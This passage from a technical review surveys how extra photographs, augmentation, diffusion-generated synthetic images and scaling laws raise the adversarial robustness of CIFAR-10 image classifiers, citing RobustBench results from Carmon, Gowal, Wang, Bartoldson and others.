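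4. A separate classifier, trained only on CIFAR-10 and with 96.0% clean accuracy, assigned the pseudo-labels.
5. They trained a new WideResNet-28-10 with the TRADES loss. Half of every batch came from CIFAR-10 and half from the new pictures, so each new picture counted a tenth as much as an original one.

The selection was far from perfect, and many of the images selected as frogs and deer showed something else. The network still reached 89.7% accuracy on clean images and 62.5% under a PGD attack tuned against it. RobustBench lists its accuracy under AutoAttack as 59.53%, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES network.

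Carmon and colleagues' controls make it likely that the new images caused the gain. The same network trained on CIFAR-10 alone, with early stopping, reached 84.5% clean accuracy and 54.1% under the tuned attack, so the new images added about eight points of robust accuracy. They also prevented robust overfitting, the decline in robust accuracy that occurred late in training without them.

Ordinary training on the enlarged dataset gave 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The photographs therefore help only in combination with adversarial training.

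When Carmon and colleagues used 100,000 new pictures instead of 500,000, about half of the gain remained, although they caution that they had not tuned the training for each amount. Robustness also improved when half of the new pictures were random and irrelevant. A network trained on only 8,000 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures plus the 500,000 unlabelled ones was more robust than one trained on all 50,000 labelled pictures alone.

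SVHN allows a direct test of how much true labels help, because its 531,000 extra images are labelled. Training on the 73,000 core images alone gave 75.3% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Adding the extra images raised this to 86.0% with pseudo-labels and only slightly higher, to 86.4%, with true labels.

In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) reached the same conclusion with a similar method, which combined pseudo-labels with a penalty for predictions that change under attack. On CIFAR-10, training on 4,000 labelled images gave about 32% accuracy under a 20-step attack. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised accuracy to 54.1%, compared with 55.5% when those same images were labelled.

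They also deliberately made the pseudo-labels worse by training the labelling classifier on fewer images. Robust accuracy barely changed as the share of wrong labels rose from 7% to 23%. With 48% wrong, robust accuracy was still 6.3 points higher than without the unlabelled images. In ordinary training, accuracy fell by almost one point for every additional point of label error.

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, used labelled photographs from a different task. They first trained a network adversarially on ImageNet, then continued on CIFAR-10. RobustBench allows a comparison with the other methods:

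| Method | Added photographs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues | None | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | ImageNet, used beforehand | 87.11% | 54.92% |
| Uesato and colleagues | 200,000 without labels | 86.46% | 56.03% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 without labels | 89.69% | 59.53% |

Hendrycks and colleagues reported that their pre-trained network beat the best earlier result by about ten points. In the table, it leads Rice and colleagues' network, which used early stopping and no added photographs, by only 1.5 points, though the pre-trained network is also smaller. Much of the ten-point gain probably reflects the weakness of the earlier baselines.

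The network sizes differ for Uesato and colleagues as well. RobustBench lists their network as a WideResNet-28-10, but its clean accuracy matches that of the 106-layer network in their paper. If RobustBench tested the 106-layer network, Carmon and colleagues did better with far fewer layers.

### When more data hurts

Uesato and colleagues also took pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, and their results got worse when they used too many. They trained a 34-layer network with three amounts and tested it with MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at each wrong class in turn:

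| Unlabelled pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 86.04% | 52.64% |
| 200,000 | 85.85% | 53.35% |
| 500,000 | 78.34% | 48.99% |

They blame the quality of the additional pictures, which they selected by search word and then by the confidence of a classifier with only the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Lower-ranked pictures were more likely to belong to none of these classes. Carmon and colleagues' selection network could reject such pictures, and their training gave each new picture little weight, which may explain why 500,000 pictures helped them.

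Network size may matter too. Uesato and colleagues found that their networks no longer fitted the larger training sets well. With 200,000 images, increasing the depth from 34 to 106 layers raised robust accuracy from 53.35% to 56.30%. They did not report results for the larger networks with 500,000 images, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

Carmon and colleagues analysed the effect of irrelevant unlabelled examples in the artificial problem. If only a fraction α of the unlabelled examples belongs to either class, the total number needed grows by a factor of 1/α², so the learner needs four times as many when half are irrelevant.

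Two theoretical papers describe cases in which adding training data hurts, even when the data is perfectly relevant. In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) studied two Gaussian classes and a linear loss. More data lowered the error on clean examples when the model was trained against a weak attacker, but raised it almost from the start when the attacker was strong. At intermediate strengths, the error fell, rose and fell again as data was added. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved that more data can also widen the difference in clean error between robust and ordinary classifiers.

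For example, suppose a single feature averages +0.3 in one class and −0.3 in the other, and the attacker can shift it by 0.4. The feature helps on clean pictures but not under attack, so a robust linear classifier should ignore it. With few examples, the estimated average may be 0.5 by chance, so the classifier uses the feature anyway. With many examples, the estimate settles near 0.3 and the classifier drops the feature, which raises clean error.

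These results are about clean error in simple models and depend on attacks strong enough to erase useful features. They don't show that more data lowers robust accuracy. In Carmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the added photographs raised clean accuracy by five percentage points and robust accuracy by eight.

### Why augmentation failed at first

Data augmentation adds variety to the existing training pictures by randomly altering them each time they are used. Nearly all CIFAR-10 training, adversarial or not, shifts pictures by up to four pixels and mirrors half of them. Stronger methods improve ordinary training further. Cutout blanks out a square of the picture. Mixup blends two pictures and their labels, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog is labelled 70% cat and 30% dog. AutoAugment applies combinations of colour changes, rotations and other distortions that an automatic search found useful.

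Rice and colleagues tested several remedies for overfitting on an 18-layer network, each with its best setting:

| Remedy | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out pictures | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| Penalty on large weights (ℓ2) | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 pseudo-labelled pictures | 59.8% | 52.9% |

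Cutout and mixup softened the decline in robust accuracy late in training but hardly raised its peak. Only Carmon and colleagues' extra photographs clearly raised the peak. The final robust accuracy with those photographs is low because it kept fluctuating between epochs, so early stopping was still necessary. Carmon and colleagues also found that Cutout and AutoAugment added essentially nothing to adversarial training without extra photographs.

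Rice and colleagues found no good middle setting between weak augmentation, which still let the network overfit, and strong augmentation, which kept it from fitting the training pictures well. Adversarial training is already a much harder task than ordinary training, so the network can handle less added difficulty. Strong distortions also produce pictures unlike those in the test set, and the network uses part of its capacity to resist attacks on these unfamiliar pictures.

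### CutMix and weight averaging

In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) made data augmentation more effective by combining it with weight averaging. Their best results came from CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and splits the label in proportion to area. If a piece of a dog picture covers a quarter of a cat picture, the label becomes 75% cat and 25% dog. Unlike mixup, CutMix preserves the contrast and fine detail of both pieces.

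Weight averaging tests the network with a running average v of its weights w. After every update,

v ← τ · v + (1 − τ) · w

with τ just below 1. At τ = 0.999, the most recent 700 or so updates make up half of the average, which is slightly less than two epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128.

The average works like an ensemble of recent versions of the network. It helps most when these versions are about equally robust but make different mistakes. Once robust overfitting begins, each new version is worse than the last and makes the average worse. CutMix delays that decline, so the average can keep improving for longer. CutMix can therefore be worth using even if it hardly improves any single version.

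Rebuffi and colleagues reported 60.07% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without external data, 2.93 points above Gowal and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16. That earlier network already used weight averaging, so averaging alone can't explain the gain.

The gain is smaller with extra photographs. RobustBench lists a WideResNet-70-16 trained with CutMix and extra photographs at 66.56%, compared with 65.87% for Gowal and colleagues' network of the same size. Other training details may differ, but one would expect a smaller gain if CutMix and extra photographs supply the same missing variety.

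*Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, by Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), shows how to use strong distortions in adversarial training. The network trains on each picture with the usual shifts and mirroring, and separately with AutoAugment's distortions. The two kinds of picture pass through separate batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values using averages over a batch, so the distorted pictures don't affect the averages used for normal ones. An added penalty keeps the predictions for different versions of a picture similar.

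Their WideResNet-34-10 has a clean accuracy of 88.71% and a robust accuracy of 57.81%, about 3.4 and 1.6 points higher than the same architecture trained using TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation.

Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, separated how hard an augmentation makes the images from how varied it makes them. More variety improved both clean and robust accuracy. More difficulty raised robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy, and beyond a certain point it lowered both. They therefore designed a more varied crop, Cropshift, which cuts out a random region and moves it to a random position, and built a broader set of augmentations around it.

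New images still contribute more than augmentation alone on the RobustBench leaderboard, where every CIFAR-10 classifier listed above 58.09% uses additional photographs or synthetic images. The leaderboard does not include Rebuffi and colleagues' 60.07% network.

### Augmentation without adversarial training

Ordinary augmentation alone gives no measurable robustness to the standard attacks. Carmon and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on shifted and mirrored pictures, as well as 500,000 extra photographs, and PGD still reduced its accuracy to 0%. Augmentation trains the network on a random sample of the possible changes to a picture, but an attacker searches for the worst one.

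Strong random noise is a partial exception if it is also added at test time. In randomised smoothing, the classifier labels many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label. If that label wins by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees, with high statistical confidence, that no change to the picture below a certain size can alter the result.

Carmon and colleagues trained such a classifier to give consistent predictions under noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, without computing any adversarial examples. Trained on CIFAR-10 alone, it had 77.9% clean accuracy and 58.6% guaranteed robust accuracy. With the 500,000 extra photographs, these rose to 80.7% and 63.8%.

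The guarantee covers a budget of only 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255. It holds for any change to the image with a straight-line length of up to 0.435, which is the length of the change when all 3,072 values shift by 2/255. A budget of 8/255 would require a guarantee up to a length of 1.74. The 63.8% is therefore not comparable with AutoAttack scores at 8/255, but no future attack within the smaller budget can lower it.

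## Synthetic images as extra training data

Extra photographs raise robust accuracy, but suitable ones can be hard to find. Those used for CIFAR-10 came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection its creators withdrew over offensive content. As a substitute, a generative model trained on the CIFAR-10 training images can produce millions of new ones. This model only supplies images, unlike generators trained to fool a classifier, so PGD is still used to create the adversarial examples. For a WideResNet-28-10, a million synthetic images have raised robust accuracy from about 54% to 63%, and 20 million with much longer training have raised it to 67%.

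### The pipeline

*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* used a million synthetic images in early 2021. Later that year, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, studied the method in detail. It has three steps:

1. Fit a generative model to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, and train an ordinary classifier on the same pictures. Neither uses any other data.
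2. Sample images from the generative model and label them with the ordinary classifier, which has 95.68% clean accuracy. Continue until each class has 100,000 images.
3. Train a new classifier adversarially on batches that mix real and synthetic images.

The loss in the last step is

loss = α · L_real + (1 − α) · L_synthetic

Each L is the average worst-case loss on images of that kind, and α is the share of real images. At α = 0.3, a batch of 1,000 images contains 300 real and 700 synthetic ones. At α = 1, the method is plain adversarial training.

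Some generators are class-conditional, meaning they take a class as input. An image generated from the class "frog" gets the label "frog", so no classifier has to label it.

### How images can help without new photographs

Synthetic images can help even though the generator was trained on the same 50,000 pictures as the classifier, because adversarial training makes poor use of those pictures. Ordinary training on them gives about 96% clean accuracy, while adversarial training without extra data gives about 85%. Labelled synthetic images give the robust classifier some of what the ordinary classifier and the generator have learned, at millions of points where it would otherwise have no label to fit.

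Gowal and colleagues argue that useful extra images must be varied and differ from the training images. Mixup, which blends pairs of images, fails the second requirement. Gowal and colleagues compared 10,000 mixup images with 10,000 training and 10,000 test images, using the internal features of Inception, an ImageNet classifier. The closest match was a training image for 90% of the mixup images and a test image for 4%. For images from a diffusion model, both shares were 29%.

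They also tested very poor synthetic images. For each class, they reduced the training pictures to 200 numbers each, fitted a multivariate Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) to those numbers, and sampled 100,000 new images, which were varied but extremely blurry. Adding these images to a training mix that was 80% real pictures still raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 from 54.44% to 55.37%. This gain is small, given that repeated runs without synthetic images varied by about 0.4 points and 80% was the best of several proportions tested.

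To explain such results, Gowal and colleagues derived conditions under which synthetic images would work as well as an unlimited supply of real ones. The labelling classifier must be right on every realistic picture. For a robust network of limited capacity, the generator must also produce every kind of picture exactly as often as it occurs in reality. With unlimited capacity, two weaker conditions replace that one:

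- The generator never produces an unrealistic image that lies within the perturbation budget of a realistic one and gets a different label.
- Every kind of realistic picture has some chance of appearing, however small.

A network with unlimited capacity can fit every synthetic image and all its permitted variations. If those images eventually include every realistic picture, with labels that are correct and never conflict, the network must be robust on realistic pictures too. Unrealistic images also take capacity to fit, but this does no harm when capacity is unlimited.

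No real generator meets these conditions. Even the Gaussian images don't, because 200 numbers can't reproduce all the detail of a photograph. Gowal and colleagues therefore measured what happens when the conditions fail. With a labelling classifier that was only 74.47% accurate, a WideResNet-28-10 still reached 58.15% robust accuracy and a WideResNet-70-16 reached 59.83%. With the usual labelling classifier, the two networks reached 60.73% and 63.58%. The large increase in labelling errors removed less than half of the gain from synthetic images for the smaller network and more than half for the larger one.

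Another test used images from a GAN as a stand-in for real data. The training images were 99% Gaussian samples and 1% GAN images. When that 1% covered all ten classes, a WideResNet-70-16 was 17 points more robust than an 18-layer network. A large network can apparently learn from a few good images among many bad ones.

### GAN images and diffusion images

Researchers usually judge a generator by its Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the Inception features of real and generated images differ in their averages and in how they vary together. Lower is better. Gowal and colleagues compared five generators by training a WideResNet-28-10 on a million images from each, mixed with real images in the proportion that worked best for that generator. The third column gives the share of synthetic images whose closest match was another synthetic image rather than a real one. An ideal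 generator would score about 33%.

| Generator | FID | Closest to another synthetic image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.44% |
| Gaussian fit | 117.62 | 99.65% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE (a variational autoencoder) | 26.44 | 75.89% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN (a GAN) | 13.78 | 70.22% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 (a GAN) | 2.57 | 44.65% | 58.17% |
| DDPM (a diffusion model) | 3.15 | 41.54% | 60.73% |

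StyleGAN2 has the lowest FID, but training on DDPM's images gave robust accuracy 2.6 points higher. FID can mislead because a generator that copied its training images would get a nearly perfect score.

BigGAN's images were too easy to classify. When a network was trained only on them, its robust accuracy was 52 points higher on new BigGAN images than on real test images. For a network trained only on DDPM images, the gap was 6 points. On the real test set, the DDPM-trained network reached 58.43% robust accuracy, four points higher than a network trained only on real images, and the BigGAN-trained network reached 43.34%.

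Gowal and colleagues then increased the supply to 100 million DDPM images:

| Network | No synthetic images | 1 million, 400 epochs | 100 million, 2,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.64% | – | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 54.44% | 60.73% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% | 63.58% | 66.10% |

Each row uses one network, so the first million images account for most of the 6.3 and 6.4 points gained in the middle column. The last column gains about 2.5 points more from the combination of more images and five times as many epochs. The ResNet-18 in that column also beats the WideResNet-70-16 trained without synthetic images, although the larger network has about 24 times as many parameters. The best result, 66.10%, is slightly higher than the 65.87% that RobustBench lists for a 2020 network of the same size trained with extra photographs.

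### When robustness transfers to real pictures

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, proved a limit on how much robustness can differ between synthetic and real images. They define R as the average distance from a picture to the nearest picture that the classifier gets wrong. If the classes are equally common in both sets, then for any classifier

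|R_synthetic − R_real| ≤ W

W is the conditional Wasserstein distance. It is the smallest possible average distance between paired images when every synthetic image is paired with a real image of the same class.

Suppose a real image of a cat lies 3 units from its synthetic partner, and the partner lies 10 units from the nearest misclassified image. An attacker starting from the real image can reach that misclassified image within 13 units by going through the partner. No misclassified image can be closer than 7 units to the real image, because it would then be closer than 10 units to the partner. Averaging over all pairs gives the bound.

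Wrong labels make W larger, since a synthetic dog labelled "cat" must be matched with a real cat. Sampling more images from the same generator leaves W unchanged. The extra images only help the classifier do as well on new synthetic images as on those it trained on, so their benefit should eventually run out. If a share p of the data is real, the limit falls to (1 − p) · W.

W is hard to compute from samples, so Sehwag and colleagues introduced a substitute called ARC. They train a network to tell real from synthetic images while an attacker perturbs both. Without an attacker, even a four-layer network is almost always right, whichever generator made the images. As the perturbation budget ε grows, the network's accuracy A(ε) falls towards 50%, and it falls sooner if the two kinds of image are alike. ARC is the area between that curve and the 50% line:

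ARC = ∫ (A(ε) − ½) dε

Sehwag and colleagues proved that W is at least four times ARC. A high ARC therefore shows that a generator is far from the real data, but a low one doesn't prove that it is close. The evidence that ARC predicts usefulness comes from an experiment with seven generators. For each, they trained a ResNet-18 on a million synthetic images and no real ones:

| Training images | FID | ARC | Robust accuracy |
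|---|---|---|---|
| Real CIFAR-10 | – | – | 48.7% |
| DDPM | 3.17 | 0.06 | 53.1% |
| StyleGAN | 2.92 | 0.32 | 45.0% |
| WGAN-ALP | 12.96 | 1.09 | 43.5% |
| DiffBigGAN | 4.61 | 1.55 | 32.4% |

ARC correctly ranked all seven generative models by how useful their images were as training data. FID ranked WGAN-ALP last, although its images were the third most useful. The one diffusion model did better than all six GANs, but it was DDPM again, so neither comparison shows that every diffusion model beats every GAN.

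With 10 million DDPM images and a WideResNet-34-10, Sehwag and colleagues reported 60.6% robust accuracy, compared with 53.1% for the original TRADES network. RobustBench lists their network at 60.27%, along with a ResNet-18 at 55.54% and a 152-layer ResNeSt at 62.79%. StyleGAN images gave only 52.5% on the WideResNet-34-10, slightly less than without synthetic images, while Gowal and colleagues gained 3.7 points from StyleGAN2. Part of this difference may come from how they mixed real and synthetic images. Gowal and colleagues chose the best proportion for each generator, whereas Sehwag and colleagues put equal numbers of both in every batch.

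Synthetic images also improved guaranteed robustness. Sehwag and colleagues used the same randomised smoothing test as Carmon and colleagues and reached 66.2% with 10 million synthetic images, compared with 63.8% for the 500,000 extra photographs.

### Better diffusion models

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model, and kept nearly the same training procedure. People can't tell the two models' images apart by eye, but EDM's have a better FID (1.82, compared with 3.28 for DDPM's).

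To test whether quality matters, they varied the number of denoising steps. Each row below uses a million images, a WideResNet-28-10 and 400 epochs:

| Generator | Denoising steps | FID | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional | 5 | 35.54 | 88.92% | 57.78% |
| Class-conditional | 10 | 2.48 | 90.96% | 62.81% |
| Class-conditional | 20 | 1.82 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
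| Class-conditional | 40 | 1.88 | 91.03% | 63.03% |
| Unconditional | 20 | 1.96 | 89.76% | 62.45% |

Lowering FID from 35.54 to 2.48 added five points, and lowering it further to 1.82 added half a point. The half-point gain is probably real, since five repeats of the 20-step run varied by only about 0.12 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that a lower FID leads to higher robust accuracy. This holds well within one family of generators, but the unconditional model's images were less useful than those from the ten-step class-conditional model, despite their lower FID. A likely reason is that an ordinary classifier had to predict the labels for the unconditional images.

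They also varied the number of images, keeping the network and the 400 epochs fixed:

| Synthetic images | Robust accuracy at the best epoch | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

The first million synthetic images added nine points, and the next 49 million added 1.2. Robust overfitting disappeared at about 500,000 images. The gains leveled off partly because training was short. Wang and colleagues count 50,000 images as one epoch regardless of how many are available, and 70% of those are synthetic in this experiment. The network therefore trains on at most 14 million different synthetic images in 400 epochs, so most of a set of 50 million goes unused.

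Longer training makes better use of a large set of synthetic images. With 20 million of them, robust accuracy rose from 63.69% after 400 epochs to 67.31% after 2,400. Without synthetic images, training for 800 epochs instead of 400 slightly lowered robust accuracy.

With a million EDM images, the best mix was 30% real and 70% synthetic. With five million, 20% real was better than 30% in all three training setups, but by at most 0.2 points. The blurry Gaussian images had worked best with 80% real images, so better synthetic images can make up more of the batch. Like Gowal and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that training on synthetic images alone gave higher robust accuracy than training on the real set alone.

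With a million synthetic images, stronger augmentations such as CutMix and AutoAugment no longer helped. Robust accuracy was 63.35% with the usual shifts and mirroring, and slightly lower with each of the five stronger augmentations tested. The synthetic images may already supply the variety that these augmentations would add.

### What the images add and what the network adds

The best results combine better images, more of them, longer training and larger networks. Some of the CIFAR-10 comparisons in Wang and colleagues' paper change only one of these:

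| Change | Robust accuracy | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| DDPM to EDM, 1 million images, WideResNet-28-10 | 60.73% to 63.96% | Labelling and augmentation |
| 1 to 50 million images, WideResNet-28-10 | 63.35% to 64.53% | Selection of the images |
| 400 to 2,400 epochs, 20 million images, WideResNet-28-10 | 63.69% to 67.31% | Nothing |
| WideResNet-28-10 to 70-16, 1 million images | 63.35% to 65.54% | Nothing |
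| WideResNet-28-10 to 70-16, 50 million images | 67.17% to 70.69% | Epochs and batch size |

The larger network added 2.2 points with a million images and 3.5 points with 50 million. This fits the idea that a small network can't make full use of so much data, although in the second comparison the larger network also trained for longer (2,000 epochs instead of 1,600). The 70.69% result, which came with 93.25% clean accuracy, was 4.6 points above that of the best earlier network trained without extra photographs. That earlier network had the same architecture and twice as many synthetic images, so the number of images can't explain the improvement.

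On CIFAR-100, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million EDM images reached 42.67% accuracy under AutoAttack and 75.22% clean accuracy. RobustBench now lists 42.66%, because a later attack fooled the network on one more image. The best earlier results under AutoAttack were 34.64% with synthetic images and 36.88% with extra photographs. With a million images and the larger network, EDM, the newer generator, beat DDPM by 4.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.3 points on CIFAR-10, even though the networks given EDM images trained for half as long. EDM also improved FID much more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, lowering it from 5.58 to 2.09.

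### Limits and costs

Synthetic images are much more useful when their generator was trained on more real images. TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with 100,000 training images in 200 classes. Without synthetic images, a WideResNet-28-10 had 21.56% robust accuracy on it. Adding a million images from an EDM trained only on TinyImageNet raised this to 23.40%, while adding a million from an EDM trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.30%. The proportion of real images also differed, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of about eight points. The results with the ImageNet generator therefore don't show how much synthetic images help without outside data.

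In Gowal and colleagues' test on full ImageNet, five million DDPM images raised robust accuracy only slightly, from 44.44% to 45.30% for a 152-layer network and by 0.2 points for a 50-layer network.

A generator's lack of variety is hard to fix by generating more images. If it rarely draws cats from behind, a larger sample contains more cats but still few from behind. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), which deals with image damage such as noise and blur, notes that a significant gap between synthetic and real images limits the value of synthetic images in training.

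Generating the images takes less compute than training on them. Wang and colleagues took 10.9 hours to generate five million CIFAR-10 images on four A100 graphics processors, so 50 million would take about 440 processor-hours. Training the WideResNet-70-16 for 2,000 epochs at their reported speed takes about 2,650 processor-hours. The images can also be reused, and Gowal and colleagues published theirs. Wang and colleagues still call it inefficient to need millions of generated images for a dataset as small as CIFAR-10.

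### Choosing images and guiding the training

Choosing better images could reduce that number. Wang and colleagues generated five million images and kept the one million that an ordinary classifier scored most confidently. This removes many badly drawn images, but it may also remove unusual ones that the robust classifier needs. Sehwag and colleagues instead kept the images that their discriminator, when attacked, was least able to distinguish from real ones. Compared with random selection, this raised robust accuracy by an average of 0.5 points in one threat model and 0.2 in another, much less than a better generator can.

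*Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) records where the target object lies in each synthetic image and uses this during training to discourage the classifier from relying on backgrounds and generation errors. The method is for ordinary recognition, so it offers no direct evidence about adversarial attacks.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* tests whether a diffusion model's internal features can guide a classifier during adversarial training. The features were varied and partly robust to attack, and adding them as a learning signal consistently improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The features and the synthetic images affected what the classifier learned in different ways, so using both can help more than adding synthetic images alone.

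## Scaling laws for network size, data and compute

Larger networks, more synthetic images and better image generators can each raise robust accuracy, but researchers with limited compute have to choose between them. A scaling law helps with this choice by estimating a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data, using a formula fitted to many training runs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted such laws to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and used them to plan a network with 73.71% robust accuracy, which still led RobustBench in April 2026. According to the same laws, more compute would raise robust accuracy only slowly, and never much above 90%.

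### The training runs

Scaling laws usually consist of power-law terms such as A/N^α, where N is the number of parameters. Each doubling of N shrinks such a term by the same proportion, so the absolute gains get smaller. If α is 0.24, the term falls by 15% when a network grows from 10 to 20 million parameters, and by another 15% when it grows to 40 million. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues used such a formula to choose the size and amount of training data for Chinchilla, a language model.

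Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters, using the TRADES loss with β = 5 and ten attack steps. The training images came from seven generator settings: EDM with five different numbers of denoising steps, and two newer generators, PFGM++ and Discriminator Guidance. FID ranged from 35.54 for five-step EDM to 1.65 for Discriminator Guidance.

They generated 100 million images with each of four settings and trained networks on 5, 10, 30, 70 and 100 million of them. They stopped at 30 million for the other three settings. Apart from rare repeats, each run used an image only once, so the results show the effect of adding new images. They measured accuracy under 40-step PGD, which takes less compute than AutoAttack and tends to give scores about one point higher.

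### The formula

The main formula has three terms:

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

L is the TRADES loss on test images, and D is the number of training images. The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and the second is the loss due to limited data. E′ is the irreducible loss, which would remain with a network of unlimited size and unlimited images.

FID affects the last two terms:

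B′ = B · (1 + FID)^(−0.28)

E′ = E · (1 + FID)^0.16

The fitted constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. The irreducible loss would be 0.48 with a perfect generator (an FID of zero) and is 0.56 at an FID of 1.65. Between these FIDs, B′ falls from 9.89 to 7.53, so additional images also reduce the loss less.

A straight line fitted to the runs converts loss into accuracy under PGD:

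accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

These constants give the following results, where the third row has the size and number of training samples of the record network:

| Parameters | Images | FID | Size term | Data term | Irreducible loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 5 million | 1.65 | 0.158 | 0.217 | 0.561 | 56% |
| 316 million | 100 million | 1.65 | 0.061 | 0.109 | 0.561 | 71% |
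| 366 million | 500 million | 1.65 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.561 | 74% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.561 | 84% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.480 | 90% |

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the five main constants to runs with Discriminator Guidance images, then fitted the two FID exponents to runs with three of the EDM settings. The formula also matched the losses for PFGM++ and six-step EDM, which they had kept out of the fit, but it didn't work well for five-step EDM, which produced the worst images.

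They also left out runs with fewer than 100 million parameters and more than 10 million good images, because small networks couldn't fit that much data and did worse than the formula predicted. Including those runs changed the constants only slightly.

### How to divide the compute

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations, such as single additions and multiplications. In these experiments a training run took about

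7,822 × N × D

operations, and the rule was never off by more than 1% in over 9,000 measurements. The largest run in the fit had 316 million parameters and 100 million images, so it took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations.

The number 7,822 follows from how the network and the attack work. A WideResNet slides its filters across the image, so it uses each weight many times. The filters' output is 32 by 32 in the first stage, 16 by 16 in the second and 8 by 8 in the third, which gives 1,024, 256 and 64 uses per weight. Most of the weights are in the third stage, so the average is only about 146 uses. Each use takes a multiplication and an addition, so one forward pass takes about 292 operations per weight.

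One iteration of adversarial training takes as much compute as 27 forward passes. The ten attack steps take the equivalent of two passes each, the clean prediction used by the attack takes one, and the TRADES loss and its gradient take six. Multiplying 292 by 27 gives about 7,900, which is close to the measured value.

With a fixed compute budget, doubling the network means halving the number of images. The loss is lowest when a slightly larger network would gain exactly as much as the lost images would cost, which happens when

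α · A/N^α = β · B′/D^β

Since α and β are almost equal, the size term and the data term should also be almost equal. Doubling the network's size reduces the size term by about 15%, and doubling the dataset reduces the data term by about as much, so the network and dataset must grow at similar rates to keep the terms equal. Bartoldson and colleagues' fit implies that, with ten times the compute, the network should be 3.0 times as large and trained on 3.3 times as many images. Hoffmann and colleagues had found nearly the same balance for language models.

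Adding more images helps less when they are poor, so more of any extra compute should go into a larger network. For five-step EDM, a simpler fit implies that with ten times the compute, the network should be 5.4 times as large and trained on only 1.9 times as many images.

The best network size for training may be larger than someone wants to use afterwards, since a larger network takes more compute to classify each image. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that halving the network's size requires only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss. Halving raises the size term by 18%, and training on about 2.3 times as many images would lower the data term enough to compensate. With the published constants, these changes require about 14% more training compute, which is slightly above their estimate but still a small increase for a network that takes half as much compute to run.

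### Testing the law

The previous record network, Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16, had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69%. According to the scaling laws, it was too large for its compute budget and should have been trained on more images. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore used about the same compute to train a WideResNet-82-8, which has 79 million parameters. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy and 93.11% clean accuracy. They also matched the previous record's robust accuracy with 20% less compute.

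They then used a larger budget to train a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters, which reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. By the compute rule, this run took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, nearly six times as many as the largest run in the fit. The formula predicts about 74% under PGD, or about 73% under AutoAttack, which is within about a point of the result.

The paper gives two figures for this network's training data, 500 million samples and 300 million unique images. The unique images came from three generators (20-step EDM, PFGM++ and Discriminator Guidance), which supplied 100 million each. Training went through the PFGM++ images about twice and the other two sets about one and a half times, for roughly 500 million samples in total. One in eight samples was a real CIFAR-10 image, so the number of passes through the synthetic images was slightly lower than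 this. The 50,000 real images accounted for about 62 million samples, so each appeared about 1,250 times.

Another network trained only on the 300 million synthetic images, using each one once. It reached 71.7% robust accuracy and 93.27% clean accuracy, also better than the previous record.

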